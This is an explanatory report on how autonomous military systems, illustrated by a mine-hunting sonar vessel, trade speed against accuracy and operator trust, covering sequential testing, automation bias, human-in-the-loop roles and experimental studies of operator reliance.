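# Trade-offs between speed, accuracy and operator trust in autonomous military systems

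## What speed, accuracy and operator trust mean, and why they conflict

An autonomous mission system is a machine or software that carries out part of a military mission, such as searching, identifying, routing or recommending, without step-by-step human control. Examples include drones that scan for vehicles, missile-defence radars that classify incoming objects, and programs that propose targets to a headquarters. Armed forces want these systems to be fast and accurate, and they want operators to rely on them. These goals conflict, so much of the work of designing or judging a system is deciding how much of one to give up for another.

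Definitions of autonomy differ in how much a machine must be able to do. The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a research programme, requires only that a system can act "with little or no human supervision". The UK Ministry of Defence also expects it to understand a commander's general intent and choose among courses of action. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, compares the two definitions and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The degree depends on the command relationship between operator and machine, the kind of decision people hand over, and how mature and reliable the machine is.

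### An example: hunting mines while ships wait

One example is an uncrewed vessel that surveys a shipping channel with sonar. Every object that returns an echo is called a contact, and the vessel must label each one as a mine or something harmless, such as a rock or an oil drum. An operator on a nearby ship sees the labels and the sonar images. Merchant ships wait until the navy declares the channel open.

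The war with Iran made this a practical problem in 2026. Military Times' *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) gave a congressional estimate of roughly 6,000 mines in Iran's stockpile, including moored mines, which float on a tether below the surface, and bottom mines, which rest on the seabed. In March, some reports said Iran had begun laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, but the US defense secretary saw "no clear evidence" of this. The US Navy had by then retired most of its minesweepers and relied partly on underwater drones that map the bottom in grid patterns and use sonar to tell mines from debris. A former commander of the US 5th Fleet warned in Fox News Digital's *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz* that even confirming a claim of mining takes time.

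Time estimates for mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz varied with the task being measured. Experts in Asia Today's *美해군, 호르무즈 해협 기뢰 제거에 해상 드론 투입* expected uncrewed craft to cut the survey of a single route from weeks to days. Shehadi and Harding (2026) reported in *Small boat fleets ready to overcome mine threats in Strait of Hormuz* that US officials thought clearing the channel could take six months after the war. In September, Stephen N R (2026) reported in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* that divers and drones had cleared the channel.

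### In, on and out of the loop

*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) describes three formal roles for the operator, taken from earlier work by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. An operator in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it. If the vessel proposes the label "harmless", the contact stays on the danger list until a person confirms. An operator on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. When the operator is out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or supervising the individual decision. One vessel can combine all three roles, steering around obstacles by itself while a person approves every label that would open a stretch of channel.

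An operator's right to intervene is useful only if there is enough time to use it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes how a US Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq in 2003 misidentified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

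### How to measure each quantity

Speed is the time from the start of a task, or from the first sensor contact, to a decision or a completed action. A vessel may label a contact in one second, but if half the contacts it labels as mines are rocks, and a diver spends an afternoon checking each rock, the channel opens late. A figure for speed therefore needs a stated end point and should include the operator's time.

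Accuracy is how often the system's judgements are right. Testers measure it on objects whose identity they already know. They need to count misses (mines that the vessel labels harmless) separately from false alarms (harmless objects that it labels mines), because a single percentage can hide the difference. If 10 of 1,000 objects are mines, a vessel that labels everything harmless scores 99% but misses every mine.

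Operator trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when a mistake would have serious consequences. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a valuable payload. The operator's trust is the willingness to rely on the vehicle with the mission at stake, while approving or rejecting its route is behaviour, which is separate from trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, which comes slightly before willingness. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

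Reliance, the behaviour at the end of that chain, means accepting, checking or overriding the system's output. It does not always match trust. As Lee and See point out, operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an operator who doubts the system may still accept every label when forty contacts are queued.

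Konaev and colleagues list three common ways to measure trust: questionnaires, observed behaviour such as following advice, and bodily signals such as brain activity or facial expression. Operators report their trust directly only in questionnaires. Observed behaviour measures reliance, and linking bodily signals to trust requires further argument, since a tense operator may be worried about the mission. Studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

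The machine's reliability is separate from both the operator's stated trust in it and how often she accepts its output. Suppose an operator rates her trust in the vessel at six out of seven and accepts 95% of its labels, and 80% of the labels are right. None of these figures can be worked out from the other two, and a designer needs all three to see what is going wrong.

### Calibrated trust and automation bias

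Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add a finer requirement, resolution, which is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A vessel might be right 95% of the time over flat sand and 70% among boulders. An operator who trusts it equally in both places may have about the right level of trust on average, but still trust it too little over sand and too much among boulders.

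Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator study that tested 25 pilots for both. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. All of them shut down the engine after a false fire alert, even though every other instrument read normal. The sample was small and nobody was in danger, but the pilots were trained and had the contrary evidence in front of them.

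The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own worse judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

### The three conflicts

Gathering more evidence improves accuracy but takes time. A second sonar pass from another angle may show that a suspicious shape casts the shadow of a boulder, and a third may resolve any remaining doubt, but the ships have to wait during each pass. Sequential testing, a branch of statistics, deals with when to stop collecting evidence. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) built the same choice into a drone simulation. One assistant answered instantly and was right 78% of the time, while another took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds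 and was right 90% of the time. The experimenters chose these figures, which therefore illustrate the trade-off but are not evidence of its size in real equipment.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports how time pressure affected people's speed and accuracy. In the experiment, 316 online participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens, some with a countdown on the screen and some without. Among participants who had no machine advice, the countdown cut the average time per puzzle from 86 to 44 seconds, and the accuracy score fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

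Human checking also takes time, and hurried checking may not reduce errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the vessel labels 100 contacts and gets 10 wrong. An unhurried operator spends two minutes on each contact, corrects 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones. A hurried operator spends 30 seconds on each, corrects 45% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones, which still leaves 10 labels wrong.

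| What the operator does | Checking time | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 minutes | 10 |
| Checks a random half, unhurried | 100 minutes | 6.9 |
| Checks all, unhurried | 200 minutes | 3.8 |
| Checks all, hurried | 50 minutes | 10 |

The hurried operator spent 50 minutes and left the channel as dangerous as before, because the errors she introduced cancel out the ones she caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control in the loop as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that similarly degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of decisions is high.

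Swaroop and colleagues found something close to this in part of their sample. Their machine adviser scored 0.70 on its own. Under the countdown, the half of the participants who relied on the adviser most did no better than it did alone, while the other half beat both the adviser and unaided people. Some of this difference is true by definition, since agreeing with wrong advice lowers a score. But when the researchers sorted people by how much they relied on the adviser in the first ten minutes, the difference persisted in the second ten. The value of a hurried check seems to depend a good deal on who does it.

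In the table, greater trust moves an operator up from checking every label towards accepting every label, and each step saves time but leaves more wrong labels uncorrected. Swaroop and colleagues measured this behaviour as over-reliance, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. Among those who saw the advice together with the puzzle, the countdown cut the time from 76 to 41 seconds and raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. Accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 because the advice was usually good, and a wrong medicine lost only the single point that the puzzle was worth. The same rise in over-reliance would be far more serious if each uncaught error were a missed mine.

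The evidence for that shift is decent but not uniform. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people each worked both with and without the countdown, and the rise in over-reliance was not statistically significant. Participants who had worked with the countdown tended to stay quick after it was removed, which blurred the comparison and should concern anyone who trains operators. In a pathology task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a small rise in reliance under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. All these studies varied the time available but not trust by itself, so they show how time pressure affects reliance but not how much of that effect occurs through changes in trust.

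### Why more trust is not always better

All else being equal, a faster or more accurate label is an improvement, but more trust is an improvement only when the operator trusted the system too little. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. A programme to increase operator trust will therefore not necessarily improve safety.

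Making a machine more accurate can also lead operators to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The operator of a better vessel may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, even though it makes fewer of them. According to Mayer, operators who discover an error tend to overcorrect and go straight from overtrust to distrust.

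### What war adds

Civilian designers face these conflicts too, but war makes them worse, partly because the opponent tries to make the machine err. Konaev and colleagues mention an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after someone altered pixels in ways invisible to the human eye. A minelayer can use cruder means, such as casings that resemble rocks or decoys that use up the vessel's time. The machine may therefore be less accurate in war than in peacetime trials, and operators whose trust was calibrated to those trials would then trust it too much.

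Feedback is also late or absent. To calibrate their trust, operators need to learn when the vessel was right, but a contact wrongly labelled harmless may lie quiet for weeks. The operator concludes from a run of uneventful days that the vessel is reliable, even though its errors may not have surfaced yet.

Delay can also cause deaths. Asia Today reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were firing on civilian ships in the strait in April 2026, so a ship that waited for a cleared channel was not necessarily safe. In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, argues that a side that decides faster will probably gain momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. The political theorist Elke Schwarz replies in the same article that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule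 it. In her view, the time pressure that makes automation attractive also weakens the human check on it.

Keith Dear of Fujitsu goes further than Jones. He argues that once a machine outperforms people on the legal tests for attacking a target, withholding authority from it becomes unethical, and that insisting on a person in the loop is "a choice to lose". His argument depends almost entirely on showing that the machine outperforms people against an opponent who is trying to deceive it. In war, the evidence for that is poor and slow to arrive.

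### Policies and Markov decision processes

A policy is a rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation. A simple policy for the vessel would be to report a mine if the estimated probability of one is above 60%, release the contact if it is below 1%, and otherwise make another pass. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or they can fit one using data or simulation, which makes it a learned policy.

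To compare policies, designers often use a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of repeated choice with four parts. The states describe the situation, including how likely this contact is to be a mine, how many ships are waiting and whether the operator is busy. The actions are what the vessel can do, such as make another pass, apply a label or ask the operator. For each state and action, the model gives the chances of moving to each possible next state. Rewards, which can be negative, put a value on what happens at each step. The term "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything from the past that affects what comes next. The best policy has the highest average total reward over the whole mission.

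Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missed mine counts as much as 50,000 minutes of waiting and that a contact has a 1% chance of being a mine. Releasing the contact now carries an expected loss equivalent to 500 minutes. Another pass takes five minutes, and if it would expose four mines out of five, it cuts the expected loss from a miss to 100 minutes. If we ignore false alarms, the vessel should look again. The answer depends heavily on the figure of 50,000, which a commander or a government has to set by deciding how much waiting is justified to avoid losing a ship.

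An MDP also captures how one decision affects later ones, which a contact-by-contact calculation leaves out. Asking the operator about one contact keeps her from the next, and a false alarm may lead her to dismiss a later warning that is correct. A designer can account for changes in the operator's trust by making it part of the state. This gives a trust-aware policy, which estimates her trust and takes it into account when choosing what to do or recommend. The vessel can't measure her trust directly, so it must infer it from the labels she accepts, checks and overrides.

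## Choosing how long the system should look before it reports

Under the simple policy, the mine-hunting vessel stopped looking at a contact once the estimated probability of a mine rose above 60% or fell below 1%. Those limits were arbitrary, but statisticians worked out in the 1940s how to derive such limits from the errors a user can tolerate and the time and resources each further look takes.

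### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Suppose the sonar software scores each contact, with higher scores for objects that look more like mines, and the vessel reports a mine when the score is above a decision threshold. Some rocks score higher than some mines, so any threshold produces both misses and false alarms. If the scores for rocks and mines follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them misses 20% of mines and reports 20% of rocks as mines, then lowering the threshold until it misses only 8% of mines raises the false-alarm rate to about 39%.

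Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes more or better evidence, and traditional tests fixed the number of observations in advance. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture, recounts how US Navy Captain Garret Schuyler objected to this during the Second World War. The navy was comparing two projectile designs, and the standard test might call for 1,000 paired firings. Schuyler pointed out that an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred that one design was obviously better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his answer in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

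### Wald's sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides after every look whether to stop. For the vessel it works as follows.

1. Make a pass and note whether the result favours "mine" or "harmless".
2. Work out how many times more probable that result is if the contact is a mine than if it is harmless. If each look is right 80% of the time, a result favouring "mine" has a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. A result favouring "harmless" has a ratio of 1/4.
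3. Multiply this ratio by the ratios from earlier looks. (Software usually adds their logarithms, which is the same thing.)
4. Report a mine if the product reaches an upper limit A, release the contact if it falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise look again.

If α is the tolerable false-alarm rate and β the tolerable miss rate, Wald's limits are A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). A commander who accepts a rate of 1 in 65 for each kind of error gets A = 64 and B = 1/64. Each look multiplies or divides the product by 4, and 64 is 4³, so the vessel stops looking when one answer leads the other by three looks.

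In practice, the last look often carries the total past the limit, so the test makes fewer errors than requested. In one simulation in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the targets were 5% false alarms and 10% misses, and the test produced 1.2% and 2.2%. The vessel's total moves in equal steps and lands exactly on its limits, so its error rates can be calculated exactly from those limits.

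To derive them, suppose the contact is a mine and the vessel needs a lead of three. The sequence mine, mine, harmless, mine, mine gives the right answer and has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2. Swapping every result gives the wrong answer with a probability of 0.2⁴ × 0.8, which is 1/64 as large. Every sequence that ends correctly has a swapped version that is 1/64 as probable, so the vessel is right 64 times out of 65. For a lead of k looks, the accuracy is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1).

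The average number of looks is the average final lead divided by the average change in the lead per look. Each look moves the lead towards the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. With k = 3, the vessel stops with the correct answer three ahead in 64 cases out of 65 and three behind in the other, so the average final lead is 2.91 and the average number of looks is 2.91 / 0.6, or about 4.8. Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, derives equivalent formulas for a gambler who wins or loses one unit per play. The vessel's test corresponds to a gambler who starts with k units and stops at zero or 2k.

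| Lead required (k) | Accuracy | Average looks | Errors per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 | 3.9 |

Each step down the table adds a little under two looks per contact. The first step prevents 141 errors per 1,000 contacts, the second 43 and the third about 11.

The test still needs far fewer looks on average than one with a fixed number. A vessel that always took the same number of looks and went with the majority would need 11 to match the accuracy at k = 3, because nine give only 98.0%. The sequential vessel averages fewer than five, since it settles 52% of contacts in the first three looks and uses the time saved on the unclear ones. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* cites a proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no test with error rates as low needs fewer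 looks on average. However, the sequential test makes the schedule less predictable. About 5% of contacts remain undecided after nine looks, so a designer has to cap the number of looks and decide how to handle contacts that reach the cap, for example by sending them to the operator.

### When mines are rare

An operator cannot judge from the accuracy in the table alone how likely a "mine" report is to be right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of contacts that are mines.

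Suppose the base rate is 2%, so that 1,000 contacts include 20 mines and 980 harmless objects. At k = 3, the vessel correctly reports 19.7 of the mines on average, but it also reports 15.1 harmless objects as mines. Only about 57% of its "mine" reports are correct, compared with 25% at k = 2 and 84% at k = 4. An operator may well lose trust in a system whose warnings are so often false, even though at k = 3 it labels 98.5% of contacts correctly. Its "harmless" labels are much more reliable, since only about one in 3,100 of the contacts it labels harmless is a mine.

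This difference suggests that the two answers should require different amounts of evidence. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen, 2013) analyses the same kind of test and shows how the base rate shifts the limits. When one contact in 65 is a mine, close to the 2% above, the rarity of mines counts as much as three looks against "mine". If a lead of four looks would be best when mines and other objects are equally common, the vessel should require a lead of seven to report a mine and only one to release the contact.

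If a lead of three would be best for equally common objects, the same adjustment makes the vessel release every contact without looking. This happens because Heesen assumes that both errors are equally bad. That assumption is plainly wrong for mines, so the limits need a separate weight for each error.

### Pricing errors and delay

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick's *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) works out the general form of the best rule when wrong actions and further observations both carry a penalty. With two possible answers, the rule again has an upper and a lower limit. A high penalty for one error means the vessel needs more evidence before it risks that error, and a high penalty for each observation brings the limits closer together.

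The previous section counted a missed mine as 50,000 minutes of waiting and a pass as five minutes. Suppose a false alarm takes 240 minutes of a diver's time and 2% of contacts are mines. Trying different pairs of limits shows that the average loss is lowest when the system reports a mine at a lead of five and releases a contact at a lead of four. The two limits are close because the rarity of mines raises the evidence needed to report one, and the harm from a miss raises the evidence needed to release a contact by almost as much. The average loss under this rule is 37.6 minutes per contact, of which 33.4 are spent looking. Requiring a lead of three for both answers would raise the average to 43.2 minutes.

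Suppose merchant ships come under fire while they wait, and the commander doubles the penalty for each minute of delay but leaves the penalties for errors unchanged. The best leads fall to four for "mine" and three for "harmless". The vessel then makes 5.0 looks per contact instead of 6.7, and it misses 15.6 mines in every 1,000 instead of 3.9. Staff should show the commander this fourfold increase in missed mines before he settles on the penalty for delay.

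QuantEcon's simulations show similar effects when some observations are stronger evidence than others. Doubling the penalty for each observation cut the average number taken from 3.34 to 1.49. Doubling the penalty for a false alarm cut the false-alarm rate from 17.6% to 7.0%, but misses rose from 9.5% to 13.6% because the rule accepted "no alarm" on weaker evidence. A designer who changes one penalty therefore has to check both error rates. In that example, the best rule was to decide immediately once the penalty per observation exceeded about a sixth of the penalty for an error.

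According to Heesen's results, a lead of three is best when an error is as bad as taking between about 44 and 154 looks, assuming that the objects are equally common, the errors are equally serious and each look is right 80% of the time. If an error is no worse than taking 100 looks, a lead above four is never best, whatever the sensor's accuracy. Long observation is worthwhile only when errors are very serious, as they are for the vessel, where missing a mine is as bad as taking 10,000 looks.

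### When repeated looks share the same error

All these figures assume that the errors on each look are independent. Two passes along the same track don't meet that assumption because they show the same side of the same object, so a boulder that casts a mine-shaped shadow on the first pass will probably do so on the second. Zerr, Stage and Guerrero studied side-scan sonar, which images the seabed on either side of the vessel, and noted that relying on the broadside view alone limits classification when the echo depends on the viewing angle.

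Suppose instead that one contact in ten in the example lies at a misleading angle. Looks at those contacts are right only 20% of the time, while looks at the rest are right 86.7% of the time. A single look is still right 80% of the time overall.

| Lead required (k) | Accuracy, independent looks | Accuracy, one contact in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 89.8% |
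| 4 | 99.6% | 90.0% |

Extra looks from the same angle can't raise this vessel's accuracy above 90%. It also reaches a lead of three after 4.1 looks instead of 4.8, so the evidence would look unusually clear in its records. Trials that score single looks wouldn't reveal the problem. Testers need to run the whole sequence on known objects and compare the final error rate with the one the formula predicts.

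A system that can't identify an object from one position can look from another. In *Active Classification*, Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme (2011) used real sonar images of an explosive device on a ship's hull. The device was easier to identify from the side than from above. Their software predicted which views would be most informative and put those first. It needed eight views to identify 15 pixels of the device correctly, compared with 38 when the views came in random order. Because the researchers counted pixels, the result shows that evidence arrived faster but doesn't measure how often explosives would be missed.

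Hollinger and colleagues also found that replanning after each view brought little or no benefit when there were only two possible answers. In such cases, a designer could work out a good order of views before the mission, which is simpler to build and test. *Adaptive multiview target classification in synthetic aperture sonar* reports that choosing views adaptively was more accurate than using angles fixed beforehand. It used data from NATO sea experiments and a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system has to infer the true state because it cannot see it directly. The studies may disagree less than they seem to, since the fixed order in the hull experiment already put the most informative views first.

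Operators typically program an underwater vehicle to inspect an object exhaustively from many angles, which uses up limited time. *Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024) instead trained a policy to take only the extra views needed to classify the object accurately. In a photorealistic sonar simulator, the policy beat existing adaptive survey methods on accuracy, efficiency and coverage rate. It still needs testing at sea, because a simulated seabed contains only the misleading shapes its designers included.

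Earlier passes can also be more useful than a simple vote count suggests. Wilby and Harbaugh observe in *Classification using multiple pass fusion* that combining individually inconclusive views can produce a confident classification. Their software analyses a new image together with earlier images of the same location. The vessel in the example reduces each look to "mine" or "harmless" and discards the image detail that a combined analysis would use.

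Adding a different type of sensor, such as a camera, is another way to get independent evidence. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this does not necessarily make a system harder to deceive. An enemy has to fool more sensors, but each new input also gives him more ways to manipulate the result. They leave open which effect is larger.

### Better sensors

A better sensor, like a better choice of views, can improve both speed and accuracy. If each look is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, a lead of two gives 98.8% accuracy after an average of 2.4 looks. The weaker sensor needs an average of 4.8 looks to reach 98.5%. But if the sharper image takes twice as long to collect, the vessel saves no time.

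Psychologists' models of human decisions also separate how fast a person gathers evidence from how much they require before deciding, as *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains. Requiring less evidence makes decisions faster but less accurate, whereas gathering it faster can improve both speed and accuracy. A navy that wants its vessel to report sooner should therefore check the tracks, viewing angles and image processing before it lowers the required lead.

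But a poor sensor does not always justify looking for longer. If murky conditions reduce the accuracy of each look to 55%, waiting for a lead of three takes 8.8 looks on average and gives the right answer only 65% of the time. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes the general pattern, in which longer observation helps most when signals are moderately clear. Very clear signals need little observation, and with very poor ones the extra accuracy is too small to justify the time.

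### When waiting makes the answer worse

The formula also assumes that the object and its surroundings stay the same while the vessel looks. In a stretch of channel with 100 contacts, two of them mines, raising the required lead from four to five for both answers adds about 14 hours to the survey and lowers the chance of missing a mine by about 0.6 percentage points. If there is a one in 500 chance during each extra hour that a boat drops a new mine on ground the vessel has already surveyed, the extra time adds nearly 3 percentage points of risk, so the longer survey leaves the channel more dangerous.

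For moving objects, such as aircraft or vehicles, old looks lose value even sooner, so a designer can make older looks count for less. If every new look reduces the weight of all earlier ones to 70% of what it was, the total can never exceed the value of about 3.3 fresh looks. The system would then never reach a decision under a rule that requires a lead of four.

A system can also attach data to the wrong object. Kahn and colleagues cited the USS Vincennes as a case where the crew rejected a correct identification. Jatho and Kroll emphasise a different failure in the same incident. In their account, the ship's Aegis system reassigned the Iranian airliner's tracking number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter. That answer, together with the airliner's course towards the ship, led to the decision to fire.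 More looks at the fighter would have made the crew more certain, so a system that adds up evidence must first check that each new look is at the same object as the earlier ones.

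## Measuring whether operators rely on the system as they should

Thresholds and sensors determine how often the vessel's labels are right, but the accuracy of the final decision also depends on the operator. To judge whether she relies on the labels as she should, testers need to know whether each label was right and what she did with it.

### Scoring right and wrong labels separately

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of labels that the operator accepts, but it can hide serious over-reliance. Suppose the vessel labels 100 contacts, 80 of them correctly, and that overriding a label always switches it to the other label.

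| Operator | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Agreement rate | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |
| Indiscriminate | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |

The selective and indiscriminate operators have the same agreement rate, and each overrides 20 labels. The selective operator corrects 16 errors and introduces four, while the indiscriminate operator corrects four and introduces 16, which leaves the channel less safe than if she had accepted every label. Measuring acceptance of right and wrong labels separately shows the difference. The selective operator accepts 95% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, while the indiscriminate operator accepts 80% of both. The acceptance rate for wrong labels measures over-reliance.

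The agreement rate also changes with the machine's accuracy. If the vessel improved to 90% accuracy and the selective operator still accepted 95% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, her agreement rate would rise from 80% to 87.5%. A manager might wrongly conclude that she had become less critical.

The time operators spend checking labels helps explain these scores. An operator who spends longer on wrong labels than on right ones has probably noticed something odd, while one who spends 30 seconds on every label may be following a routine. Accepting a label does not prove that it influenced the operator, who might have reached the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the machine's advice and let the operator change the answer.

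Over-reliance on an accurate system is hard to measure because the system produces few wrong labels. If operators accept half of ten wrong labels, the margin of error on that 50% rate is about 31 percentage points either way. With fifty wrong labels, it is still about 14 points. In the earlier example, when the vessel required a lead of three looks, only about one "harmless" label in 3,100 was wrong. Ten such errors would take about 31,000 labels to appear, so testers have to plant known errors instead.

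### What trust questionnaires add

A single questionnaire score can combine several attitudes. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separates trust in a system's capability and reliability from trust in its sincerity and ethics. A targeting system that holds fire when civilians may be nearby carries out fewer strikes, so an operator could rate it lower on reliability and higher on ethics. Averaging the two ratings would hide that difference.

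*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against enemy air defences. They directed four collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter. In each mission, a tablet displayed five objects and, for each one, a confidence level from the aircraft's combined sensors that it was a real target and not a decoy. Participants could inspect the individual sensor readings, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

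Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. The average was 3.82 in missions that the researchers classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad ones. These ratings had no significant correlation with how often participants followed recommendations or identified objects correctly. Scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both, at 0.48 for following recommendations and 0.41 for accuracy. But a correlation of 0.48 accounts for about 23% of the variation in how often participants followed recommendations, so even the longer questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording what operators do.

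Scielzo and Lin also concluded that early recommendations anchored trust for the rest of a mission. However, their paper gives two different schedules of good and bad recommendations. In the results section, mission 3 starts with three good recommendations and mission 4 has only bad ones, but in the design table, mission 3 has only bad ones and mission 4 starts with two good ones. If the table is correct, participants gave high ratings to a mission with no good recommendations, and the 3.82 average includes that mission. The anchoring result needs to be replicated before anyone designs training around it.

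Physiological data were harder to collect because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands. Only the pilots' heart-rate data were usable, and they were noisy.

A US Army trial found no overall effect of reliability on trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators a simulated target-identification aid that was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the others. During a 60-minute mission, each operator searched a busy civilian area for an important target and checked the aid's alerts about armoured vehicles. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but on single questions, operators with the more accurate aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain.

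The trial was too small to show that reliability doesn't matter. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and expected a difference of one standard deviation. With 11 people per group, only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more could reach statistical significance, and the observed difference was below 0.2. The task may also have weakened the effect, since operators who must verify every alert have little need to trust the aid.

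Fatigue may have mattered too. Participants typically arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and the gap in trust between the two aids was largest among the most tired participants. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired operators became more sensitive to the aid's accuracy. The study divided just 22 people among two aids and three levels of fatigue, so this is only a lead for further research.

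### False alarms and misses

The less accurate aid in the Army trial produced 30% false positives, compared with 10% for the better one. Wilson and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that both false alarms and misses reduce trust and harm performance. Trust falls particularly when the machine misclassifies a target that the operator considers easy. Labelling an obvious oil drum "mine" may therefore reduce trust more than an error on an ambiguous shape, even though each counts as one false alarm.

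The two kinds of error also call for different behaviour from operators. In the earlier example, at a lead of three looks, only 57% of the vessel's "mine" reports were correct, while nearly all its "harmless" labels were. An operator who checks every "mine" report and accepts most "harmless" labels is therefore responding sensibly. Asking how much she trusts the system as a whole would not reveal this, so testers should record acceptance separately for each label.

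### A fast assistant against a slow one

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, by Christopher Baker and colleagues, used a drone simulation to test how an assistant's speed affects reliance, comparing a fast assistant with a slower, more accurate one. Seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dim landscape from a moving drone. A coloured aiming mark showed whether the assistant judged an object to be a target, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. Each participant completed six blocks of 50 objects, three with each assistant.

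| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's programmed accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| Participants' accuracy when it was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when it was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Participants' overall accuracy, calculated from the rows above | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Simulated teams of eight when it was wrong | 74.1% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance", while delayed advice gave people time to form their own view. But overall, participants with the fast assistant did about one percentage point better than the assistant alone, while those with the slow assistant did almost three points worse than it did alone. The slow assistant's users resisted its errors more often, but they also rejected some of its right answers, which far outnumbered the errors.

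The experiment can't show that timing caused the difference, because the slow assistant was also more accurate. Still, one might expect people to accept errors more readily from a more accurate assistant, so the result gives some support to an effect of timing. Separating the effects of speed and accuracy would require testing a fast, accurate assistant and a slow, inaccurate one. A block without an assistant would also show how many errors people made because the scene was dark.

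The paper describes the delay inconsistently. According to one passage in the methods, the mark's colour showed the assistant's assessment immediately, but according to another, the slow assistant took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to change the colour. If the delay worked as intended, some participants may have answered before they saw the advice. Their answers would then be independent because the advice came too late, not because they had weighed and rejected it. The paper also describes the lighting and workload as fixed in one place and as alternating between low and high in another. If workload changed along with the assistant, it is another possible cause.

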